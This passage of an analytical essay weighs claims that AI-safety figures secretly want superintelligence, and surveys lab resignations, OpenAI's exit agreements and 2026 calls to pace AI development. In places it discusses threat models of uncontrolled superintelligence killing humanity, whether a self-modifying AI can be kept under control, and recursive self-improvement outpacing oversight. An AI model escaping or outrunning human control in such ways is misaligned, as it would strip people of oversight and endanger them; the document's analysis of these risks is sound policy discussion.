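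Some philosophers use "humanity" in the broad sense. The peer-reviewed article *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) cites Nick Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants, provided they have at least our moral status. Two people can therefore agree that we should prevent human extinction but want incompatible things. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophy paper on the same ambiguity, adds that whether we ought to prevent extinction often depends on which meaning we choose. But Torres doesn't quote such a definition from Yudkowsky or Soares, and infers theirs from Yudkowsky's statements about the future.

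Torres's own ethics also make a peaceful replacement harder to condemn than the review suggests. In the peer-reviewed article, Torres identifies, with some qualifications, as an "equivalence theorist", someone who thinks extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes. An equivalence theorist would not object if everybody freely chose not to have children and the species died out. The same ought to apply if people freely chose to have posthuman children and then lived out their own lives.

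Yet Torres writes in the review that the outcome is the same with or without control, although an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill eight billion people and a controlled one need not kill anyone. Torres could answer that nobody would ask ordinary people for their consent, and the review does predict that posthumans would push them aside and eventually eliminate them. That is a serious objection, but it is an objection to force, and its strength depends on what Yudkowsky would allow.

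### The footnote and the remarks in context

MIRI attached the footnote to the heading "The Objective: Shut it Down" in its 2024 communications strategy. It wrote that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic" and that it wanted humanity to build them, but only after learning how to do so safely. Torres quotes the footnote accurately, and it is clear evidence that superintelligence is an eventual goal of the institute. But it gives little support to Torres's further claim that the authors want superintelligence "as quickly as possible", since "someday" sets no deadline and MIRI uses the same document to ask the major powers to stop frontier development worldwide.

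The charge of concealment is partly fair. Torres contrasts the footnote with a line in the book, "Humanity could still decide not to build it", which most readers would take as a hope that nobody ever will. On the book's website, the page for a protest in Washington, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, includes the organisers' prediction that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. Another page, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, discusses how cleverer people might manage to align one. The condition is therefore public, but someone could read the book and join the march without learning that MIRI thinks a permanent ban would be tragic.

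Yudkowsky's longest remarks about a posthuman future come from an early 2023 Q&A with the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. According to *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A*, the host Ryan Sean Adams asked him to imagine humanity coexisting with superintelligence in a hundred years and explain how that had happened. Yudkowsky predicted that somebody would have solved alignment and that, if there were any humans, the superintelligences were "being quite nice to them".

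He then wondered whether it would be ethical to have human children once people could have transhuman ones, and compared an unenhanced child to a "very crippled" one. He said the happy future looks like "beings of light having lots of fun" in a network of computers powered by the Sun. He added that people might be sentimental enough to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and keep the planet as a park.

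Torres quotes most of this, but leaves out the mention of kindly superintelligences and Yudkowsky's aside that some friends strongly disagreed with him about whether humans in their present form should still be around. Torres also reports him as saying that everyone in the AI safety camp had always been fighting for this future. Yudkowsky said something close to that about people who had been in the field for a long time, then corrected himself: "Maybe not literally everyone", but "the whole old crew".

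The park also sounds less sinister in context, though the omitted lines don't change what he hopes for. He was talking about preserving the Earth in a future where engineers might take the Sun apart, and the humans in his sentence seem to move away rather than die. He also saw a case, which Torres does quote, for letting existing people refuse brain upgrades. But he didn't explain who would decide to clear the Earth or what would happen to anyone who wouldn't leave, and he plainly doubts that people should go on having unmodified children.

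In a conversation with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram in late 2024, Yudkowsky said that he wasn't concerned about "being replaced by a better organism" but was worried that the organism wouldn't be better. He most likely said this about twenty minutes into MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), a debate of more than four hours, where the contents list shows a segment on "species succession" followed by one on consciousness and value. In Torres's older terminology, Yudkowsky was describing normative extinction.

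Yudkowsky made the most damaging remark in an exchange with Daniel Faggella, who hosts The Trajectory, a podcast about how AI will carry life beyond humanity. He said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to get "godlike things" that still cared about each other and had fun, he "would ultimately make that trade-off". Torres acknowledges that Yudkowsky insisted nobody faces this choice, but then writes that Yudkowsky would "happily" make the trade, which is stronger than "ultimately". Even so, most people would refuse, and a hypothetical choice can still reveal what someone values. Anyone whose first concern is the survival of *Homo sapiens* has good reason to distrust Yudkowsky about what should come after the race.

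### Wanting superintelligence someday and building it now

The claim about goals is true of Yudkowsky, and the footnote shows that it is also true of MIRI's official position. Torres can reasonably include both in TESCREAL if the term describes what people hope for. But those hopes don't make them supporters of the race, for much the same reason Brennan gave about people who share assumptions and little else.

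Yudkowsky wanted a posthuman future when he was trying to build superintelligence, and he still wants one now that he campaigns against building it. Torres quotes his prediction in the early 2000s that his institute's team would build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010". He changed course because he came to think alignment was much harder than he had assumed. Since he kept the same goal throughout, that goal can't by itself explain why anyone is racing.

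In the Salon article, Torres writes that Larry Page, who ran Google when it bought DeepMind, considers digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thinks things will almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Page worried that "AI paranoia" would delay the digital utopia. Yudkowsky would accept digital successors too, but he thinks the ones the labs are on course to build would kill everyone and leave nothing worthwhile behind. Google went on to finance one of the leading AGI labs, and Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would halt that lab's frontier work.

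Caring about the far future also gives little reason to hurry. If a posthuman civilisation could last until a billion years from now, starting fifty years late would shorten its lifetime by one part in twenty million. Cutting the chance of losing the whole future by a single percentage point would therefore be worth 200,000 such delays. People who hold these values and are still in a hurry must have another reason. One that Torres mentions in Salon is that some transhumanists hope to escape death by uploading their minds, which requires the technology to arrive while they are alive. That hope may well explain some of the enthusiasm for AGI, but it is hard to reconcile with campaigning for a halt that could last for decades.

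Yudkowsky's plans for the halt are more distinctly transhumanist. In an interview just after his TIME article appeared, he said that a saner planet would shut AI down and work on enhancing human intelligence. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a blog post arguing for such enhancement, likewise reports that he sees it as a main way out once somebody has delayed AGI. The book's website explains why enhancement might help with alignment, which people must solve on the first attempt. Einstein worked out general relativity mostly by thinking hard, long before anyone observed the discrepancies in satellite clocks, and smarter people might solve alignment in a similar way.

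This strengthens Torres's case on the goal claim, since choosing children's genes to raise their intelligence is close to what Gebru and Torres mean by eugenics. It also lengthens the halt, because children conceived this way in 2026 would not finish their doctorates until the 2050s. Yudkowsky himself doubted there would be time for them. In the LessWrong discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one participant argued that making many human geniuses would be much safer than making an alien one and would bring most of the hoped-for benefits. A transhumanist who believes this could see human enhancement as largely replacing superintelligence, and would have little reason to want AGI companies at all.

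### A conditional halt compared with a permanent ban

Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but doubts that anyone is close to building one. They disagree about whether the labs should ever resume work once stopped.

| Situation | Conditional halt (MIRI) | Permanent ban (Torres, Stop AI) |
|---|---|---|
| This year | Labs stop developing frontier AI | Labs stop trying to build superintelligence |
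| Alignment is still unsolved in 2060 | The halt continues | The ban continues |
| Experts wrongly believe they have solved it | Somebody may build a superintelligence, and everyone may die | The ban continues |
| Researchers really have solved it | Somebody may build one safely | The ban continues |

Stop AI, an activist group that Torres cites with approval, asks governments to ban "smarter-than-human AI". OpenAI and Anthropic would have to abandon their present plans under either this demand or MIRI's, so a lab's staff and investors would hardly notice the difference this year. MIRI's demand may even be stricter, because its draft treaty would prohibit training runs as large as ones companies had already completed by 2025, whatever the resulting model could do.

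MIRI's disagreement with Torres could stay theoretical for a very long time. Torres believes nobody can ever control a superintelligence. If Torres is right, and the people in charge of MIRI's halt judge the evidence honestly, they will never lift the halt, so neither side would allow a superintelligence to be built.

Torres has more reason to worry about experts who are mistaken. During a conditional halt, companies that hoped to resume would have a strong incentive to fund research showing that it was safe, and governments would grow tired of the monitoring. After thirty years, a persuasive but faulty solution might be enough to end the halt. A permanent ban has no safety test that would end it, although a later government could repeal it. But under a permanent ban, humanity would also give up a superintelligence that really was safe, along with any cures for diseases it might have found.

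Torres's argument against ever lifting the ban draws on Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. In a passage Torres quotes in Truthdig, Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. A superintelligence would keep learning and rewriting its own code, so its makers would need a "perpetual safety device" to guarantee that every new version was as safe as the last.

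Small risks do add up under those conditions. If each new version had a 0.1% chance of turning dangerous, the chance of getting safely through a thousand versions would be about 37%, and through five thousand, less than 1%. But this assumes the risk stays constant. If the first version had a 1% chance of turning dangerous and each later one had half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never exceed 2%. Yampolskiy's comparison to perpetual motion doesn't rule this out, because there is no law in it against a steadily falling risk like the physical law against perpetual motion.

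Yudkowsky and Soares write that the alignment problem is "possible to solve in principle", but Torres finds no convincing reason for this in their book. Yampolskiy's point is a bigger problem for the labs than for MIRI. The labs plan to keep building while each generation of AI helps align the next, so they need the risk to fall quickly from the start. MIRI wants them to wait until somebody knows how to reduce it.

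### Opponents who never want it built

Stop AI, which activists formed in Oakland in 2024, wants the same permanent ban as Torres. In its proposal, the group says its reasons include preventing human extinction and mass job loss, and that it wants human thought to stay at the forefront. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organiser announced a peaceful sit-in at the company's entrance for 21 October 2024 and wrote that the group refused to work with any activist who had other plans. Police have arrested some members for blocking OpenAI's doors, according to the encyclopedia entry *Stop AI*.

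The group's demand for a ban is incompatible with the claim that its members still want superintelligence later, unless they privately hope the ban will fail. The demand is weaker evidence about safety researchers, because people who protest outside an AI company aren't necessarily researchers. Yampolskiy is a researcher, but his argument is about what people can control, and someone could accept it and still wish for a posthuman future.

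Some opponents argue from security instead. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argues that the world has avoided nuclear disaster through statecraft and luck, sometimes narrowly, and that nobody can assume the luck will hold with a technology beyond human control. It calls preventing superintelligence outright the "common-sense response". A person could accept this argument without caring about settling other galaxies.

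The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence proposed that public opinion also help decide when a conditional halt ends. Hardin reports that only 5% of respondents in the accompanying US poll supported the current unregulated development. MIRI's draft treaty leaves the decision to end a halt to experts. For someone who shares Torres's fear of posthuman successors, requiring public support is an improvement on that, because ordinary people could refuse to let anyone build a superintelligence even after experts had declared it safe.

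## Researchers who resigned from the labs, 2023 to early 2026

MIRI and Stop AI criticise the labs from outside. Between 2023 and early 2026, researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also quit and warned the public about AI. Their objections ought to count for more than a signature on a petition, because they had seen frontier development first-hand and at least one of them risked most of his savings to talk about it. But they objected to quite different things, and several of them soon joined or founded another frontier lab.

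### Hinton's departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton had worked part-time at Google for a decade when he left in the spring of 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023), he told the New York Times that he was worried about misuse of AI and that researchers should slow its development until they understood the risks better. He had once believed that general AI was decades away. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) reports that he now expected it sooner and put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

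Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He posted this on Twitter to correct the Times, which had implied earlier that day that he left to criticise Google. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces the post. His complaint was about the technology, whoever built it, and he later signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

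Hinton spent his career making neural networks work better, so he isn't a safety researcher. The origin claim hardly fits him either. His 1986 paper on backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all of today's models, predates most of the movements in the TESCREAL acronym.

### OpenAI after Altman's removal

The resignations at OpenAI followed a failed attempt to replace its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples. Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss him, said the following May that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also voted to dismiss him. Fortune (2025) cites reporting by Karen Hao that Sutskever did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", which implies that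 Sutskever still expected AGI to be built.

Altman returned five days later, after employees and investors pressured the board. Sutskever apologised for his part, and three directors who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

William Saunders, a research engineer on OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in February 2024. OpenAI had set up the team in 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Saunders at first declined to explain why he had left. In June he said he had not joined OpenAI to "put things out into the world and see what happens", and in September he testified about the company to a US Senate subcommittee.

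Daniel Kokotajlo came to OpenAI in 2022 from an AI safety organisation, so the origin claim is true of him. The company asked him to forecast AI progress. In his previous job he had thought AGI might arrive in 2050, but by June 2024 he thought there was a 50% chance it would arrive by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

In a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, Kokotajlo described losing faith in OpenAI's precautions. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review new models before release. He said that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release when it found out. He also said some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. In 2023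 Kokotajlo told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He quit in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team together, both resigned in mid-May. Goldman and Kahn (2024) contrast their departures in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", while Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities.

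Leike had a concrete grievance against OpenAI, which had publicly promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never got that share. Alignment researchers test their methods by training models, so they can do little without chips. OpenAI dissolved the team the week its leaders left. Yet Leike ended by asking the remaining employees to "learn to feel the AGI" and to behave with the gravity the work deserved. He wanted them to build AGI more responsibly and didn't ask them to stop.

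More people left OpenAI over the summer of 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. He thought those who left were "sort of individually giving up". That may be too simple, since John Schulman, a co-founder who left for Anthropic that month, said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Kokotajlo also admitted that he couldn't speak for everyone.

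### What OpenAI asked departing employees to sign

Few former employees had criticised OpenAI before May 2024, because the company's exit agreement banned them from doing so for the rest of their lives. It also banned them from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many employees was worth millions of dollars. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms on 17 May 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024).

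OpenAI also pressed people to sign quickly. Some had seven days, which left little time to get legal advice on a lifelong contract. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's second article, on documents leaked to Vox. Most people signed. OpenAI told one person who didn't that he might be unable to sell his shares. Employees of a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, so a person excluded from those sales might own valuable shares but be unable to turn them into cash.

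Kokotajlo was the first person known to have refused to sign. He valued his equity at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and was prepared to lose all of it. TIME puts the equity at about $2 million.

Altman apologised the day after Piper's first article. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and should have. But the leaked documents included papers, signed by Altman and other executives, that provided for the loss of equity, Gizmodo reported. He may have signed them without reading them, so they don't prove that he lied, though they make his ignorance harder to believe. In April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov's declaration supported a brief by twelve former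 employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the first article. On 23 May it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork and release people from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated one, so some of the best-informed leavers may have remained bound.

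Before OpenAI dropped the clause, a former employee's silence was very weak evidence of what they thought of the company. Even Sutskever's praise is hard to interpret, because he published it nine days before the change.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

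The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their own systems and have almost no duty to tell anyone. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but training a dangerous model may be perfectly legal. That leaves employees among the few people who can hold a company to account, and confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. They asked companies to accept four principles:

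- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people have earned.
- It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
- It will let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

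An AI company could agree to all of this and still start training a larger model immediately. The signers also began by saying they believed AI could bring "unprecedented benefits". Neither Sutskever nor Leike signed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline and that rigorous debate was crucial.

Some signers wanted more than the letter asked for. Kokotajlo told the Times that democratically accountable institutions should be in charge, "instead of just a couple of different private companies racing with each other". In August, he and Saunders wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing for models costing more than $100 million to develop. They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but wrote that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it" (quoted in Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety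 Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

### Brundage and Adler

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as its senior adviser on readiness for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he called the role "essentially my dream job", but he wanted to publish more freely than the company allowed and to be less biased, since people reasonably distrust policy advice from someone with a financial stake in the answer. He added that policymakers often dismiss industry warnings about rapid progress as hype, and he hoped they would listen to an outsider. Critics such as Emily Bender make the same complaint about hype.

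Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either, though he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. The company broke up his team when he left. Rosie Campbell, a colleague on the team, left soon afterwards because she no longer saw a place there for her kind of work. Brundage still thought most people who got the chance to work at OpenAI should take it, including those who would be improving its models.

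Brundage objected to the race between countries. He thought that trying to beat autocracies to AGI would encourage everyone to cut corners on safety and make an attack on Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, more likely. He also thought AI should eventually free people from having to work for a living, and considered this one of the best reasons to build AGI. So he shares the labs' goal of building AGI, but his hopes for it were more modest than a posthuman civilisation. He later founded a nonprofit institute that promotes outside audits of frontier models.

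Steven Adler objected to the race more directly. He had led safety work on OpenAI's product launches and longer-term systems, and he left late in 2024 after four years. He announced his departure on 27 January 2025, and Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, quotes his reasons. "An AGI race is a very risky gamble, with huge downside," Adler wrote. He said that no lab had solved alignment, and that racing faster made it less likely that anyone would solve it in time. He was "pretty terrified" by the pace and wondered whether humanity would survive until he retired.

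Adler's main point was that the labs are in a bad equilibrium, in which none of them can improve matters by changing course alone. If one lab is careful, another can cut corners and catch up, so they all hurry. Altman's response to DeepSeek the same day was an example. The Chinese company had just alarmed investors with a cheap and powerful model, and Altman said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. Adler has since worked independently and published his own safety tests of OpenAI's models.

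### Sharma and the departures of early 2026

Several safety researchers had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who had joined Anthropic in August 2023 and led its safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. Some headlines called him Anthropic's head of AI safety, which is a broader job. One was NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, though the article itself gives his actual role.

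News reports made the letter Sharma posted on X sound more like an accusation than it was. He wrote that "the world is in peril", but in the next sentence, quoted in Hawley's *A 'World in Peril'* (2026), he blamed "a whole series of interconnected crises", not just AI or bioweapons. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) presented his line about constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" as a complaint about the safety team. He was writing about the whole organisation, and he said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society at large. He didn't name any Anthropic decision he thought was wrong or ask the company to slow down. He said he might study poetry and wanted to practise "courageous speech".

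Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced in the New York Times that she had resigned because the company was starting to put advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and she feared that OpenAI would come under pressure to exploit what it learned. Her complaint is serious, but it would also apply to a company with no interest in superintelligence.

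Lichtenberg writes that Sharma's letter got about a million views in two days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's post in 2024. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got more than 100 million views.

### What they did next

Some of these people campaigned afterwards, while others worked independently, joined a rival lab or founded one.

| Person | Left | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
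| Hinton | Google, 2023 | Campaigned |
| Saunders | OpenAI, February 2024 | Campaigned |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Campaigned and did independent research |
| Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Founded a lab |
| Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Joined a rival lab |
| Markov | OpenAI, 2024 | Joined a rival lab |
| Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | Joined a rival lab |
| Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Did independent research and advocacy |
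| Adler | OpenAI, late 2024 | Did independent research |
| Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Planned to study poetry |

Kokotajlo's research was closely tied to his campaigning. He founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* has two endings, and in the one where the companies keep racing, AI kills nearly everyone.

Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after he resigned, to "continue the superalignment mission", as Fortune (2024) reported. This fits his stated belief that somebody had to work out how to control superhuman AI, and that OpenAI wasn't giving him the means. Alignment researchers also have a good reason to work at frontier labs, which have the most capable models. But Anthropic was competing with OpenAI, so his move didn't reduce the number of companies in the race. Anthropic's alignment research also helps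 it sell models. Goldman notes that some of the best ways of stopping a chatbot from writing malware, or explaining how to make a bioweapon, came from people working on AGI safety.

In June 2024 Sutskever and two partners founded another lab, Safe Superintelligence, which says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". On its website, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company says it will "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while making sure that safety stays ahead. Because it sells nothing in the meantime, it has no chatbot to release before a competitor's, which removes one of the pressures Leike complained about. It still needs the same chips, engineers and investors as other labs. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), and a month earlier it had gained access to Nvidia's newest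 computing platform.

Dario Amodei had left OpenAI to found Anthropic for similar reasons, and OpenAI began as a safer alternative to Google. People who found labs for such reasons object to who is winning the race or how they are running it. This doesn't make Leike or Sutskever insincere about the danger, and either might welcome a treaty that slowed everyone down. But their resignations aren't evidence that they would, and on the conduct claim both still count as participants in the race.

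### Complaints about OpenAI and objections to the race

The complaints differ in whether the employer could have resolved them by behaving better. Leike's published reasons for leaving would not have applied if OpenAI had given the Superalignment team its computing power and put safety ahead of products, nor would Markov's if Altman had been honest about the exit agreements. Adler would still have been worried, because a well-behaved OpenAI would have had the same rivals. Hinton's concerns would also have remained, since he already thought his employer was behaving well.

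Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of ignoring its own safeguards and also objected to private companies racing in secret. Brundage was much kinder to OpenAI, but he did not think any lab was ready for AGI, and he wanted governments to act faster.

None of them asked for a permanent ban on superintelligence when they resigned. Their resignations therefore do little to refute the goal claim, and a few of their remarks support it. The conduct claim is false of Kokotajlo after April 2024. It was at least partly true of him before then, since he spent two years at OpenAI. He told Goldman that he didn't regret joining and had probably done some good there, but wished he had left sooner.

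Kokotajlo also offered Goldman an explanation for the race that competes with the TESCREAL thesis. He said that what counts as a reasonable opinion inside a company depends on what most colleagues think and on "the incentives that the people are under". He was therefore not surprised that each company concludes humanity would be better off if it won. If he is right, people with different philosophies would reach the same convenient conclusion after a few years of holding the company's equity. Incentives explain less about the earliest employees, who joined when AGI companies had little to sell.

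### What Kokotajlo's refusal adds

Signing a petition carries little risk, so slightly uneasy people sign alongside terrified ones. Suppose half of a lab's employees sincerely believe it is reckless, and that 90% of them would sign a letter saying so, as would 60% of the other half. An employee who signs is then only 60% likely to be sincere, up from 50% before signing. Suppose also that 10% of the sincere employees would risk $1.7 million for the right to criticise the company, but only 0.5% of the others would. An employee who takes that risk is about 95% likely to be sincere.

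The numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would lead to the same conclusion. It would also be unfair to hold a signed exit agreement against anyone, because in the example 90% of the people who sincerely believe the lab is reckless keep their money and say nothing.

When Kokotajlo refused to sign, he risked losing all of his OpenAI equity. OpenAI never took it, but he could not have known that at the time. His willingness to lose it makes it unlikely that he predicted AGI by 2027 for profit, though such a prediction makes OpenAI shares look more valuable.

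Most of the others risked less, at least in ways that anyone can measure. Hinton was 75 and could have retired. Leike had a new job within a fortnight, and investors put billions into Sutskever's new company. Even Kokotajlo's sacrifice is evidence of how strongly he felt, not of exactly what he wanted, because he made it to keep his freedom to criticise OpenAI. His opposition to the race is clear from how he used that freedom.

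## The 2026 calls for a slowdown from lab staff and chief executives

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis did not sign the 2023 pause letter. By mid-September 2026 all three had publicly backed some kind of slowdown, as had Elon Musk, who had signed the letter. Many of their employees had raised the subject that summer.

On 28 July, staff at the leading AI companies published a one-page statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The statement's website later showed 1,171, and by September the total had passed 1,300, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan, Meta's chief scientist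 Shengjia Zhao, Amodei, and Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. Some of them do safety research, but Pachocki, Kaplan and Zhao direct work to make models more capable.

The signers wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, with models doing much of the work of designing and training their successors. Progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

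They asked for the means to slow down later. Stan cites NBC's observation that they didn't ask anyone to pause or slow down now. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the request, which required nothing of either company.

Still, any serious slowdown would need such tools, because nobody can enforce a limit on training without checking who is training what. MIRI had been asking governments since 2024 to prepare an "off-switch" for the same reason. The July signers committed themselves only to having one, while MIRI wants governments to use it.

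Several signers explained their reasons on the statement's website. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race "deadly" and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, so that people would know this and also know that everyone else knew it. A worried researcher may keep quiet for years because they think their colleagues aren't worried, and a public list of a thousand names makes that harder to believe. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the US government.

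### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, Pacific time, and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He had been at Anthropic for a few months at most. His job had been to make models more capable, but his warning closely resembled those of the safety researchers who had resigned before him.

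Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic, in his view, understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to do it themselves. Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic on this argument, and Coxon gave it as his reason for leaving.

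He also wrote that talk of extinction "is not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company and, like Hubinger, stayed in his job, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. According to Nolan, Marks said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that researchers have only "methods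 that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Their replies matter more than Coxon's posts for judging whether the fear is sincere. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, and saying publicly that the company has no plan for its central problem is unlikely to attract investors. Its official response was much more conventional. *I Agree With Jacob*, a software blogger's account of the affair (paddo, 2026), reports that the company told CBS it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". If the fear were a sales technique, the press office would probably repeat it and the researchers would play it down.

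Hubinger's estimate is also less unusual than it sounds. Nolan points to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure is more alarming because it covers a single decade, but someone doesn't have to come from the rationalist or longtermist movements to give an estimate of that size.

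paddo counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post by 13 September. Sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before it appeared. That suggests he had planned the announcement with a newspaper, as people with something to announce often do.

A better objection is that Coxon may not have known much about Anthropic, where he had worked only briefly. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, found Coxon's interviews underwhelming and wanted harder evidence from inside the company. Coxon did not describe any hidden incident or broken rule. His account of Anthropic's motives is credible mainly because Hubinger and Marks, who knew the company better, agreed with much of it.

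Coxon left before any of his Anthropic equity had vested, according to paddo. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said he was leaving the industry altogether. Unlike Leike and several others, then, he didn't move to a rival. On the conduct claim, his resignation counts against the idea that everyone who trains these models supports the race, but it has little bearing on safety researchers. Hubinger and Marks, who are safety researchers, are in a more awkward position because they take part in a frontier lab's work while saying publicly that such work might kill everyone. The conduct claim is therefore at least partly true of them, whatever they would prefer the industry to do.

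### What Amodei proposed on 12 September

Four days later, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and gave two reasons why he had become convinced of this.

One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because models were helping to build the next models, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. He thought it could advance faster than people's ability to control AI and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

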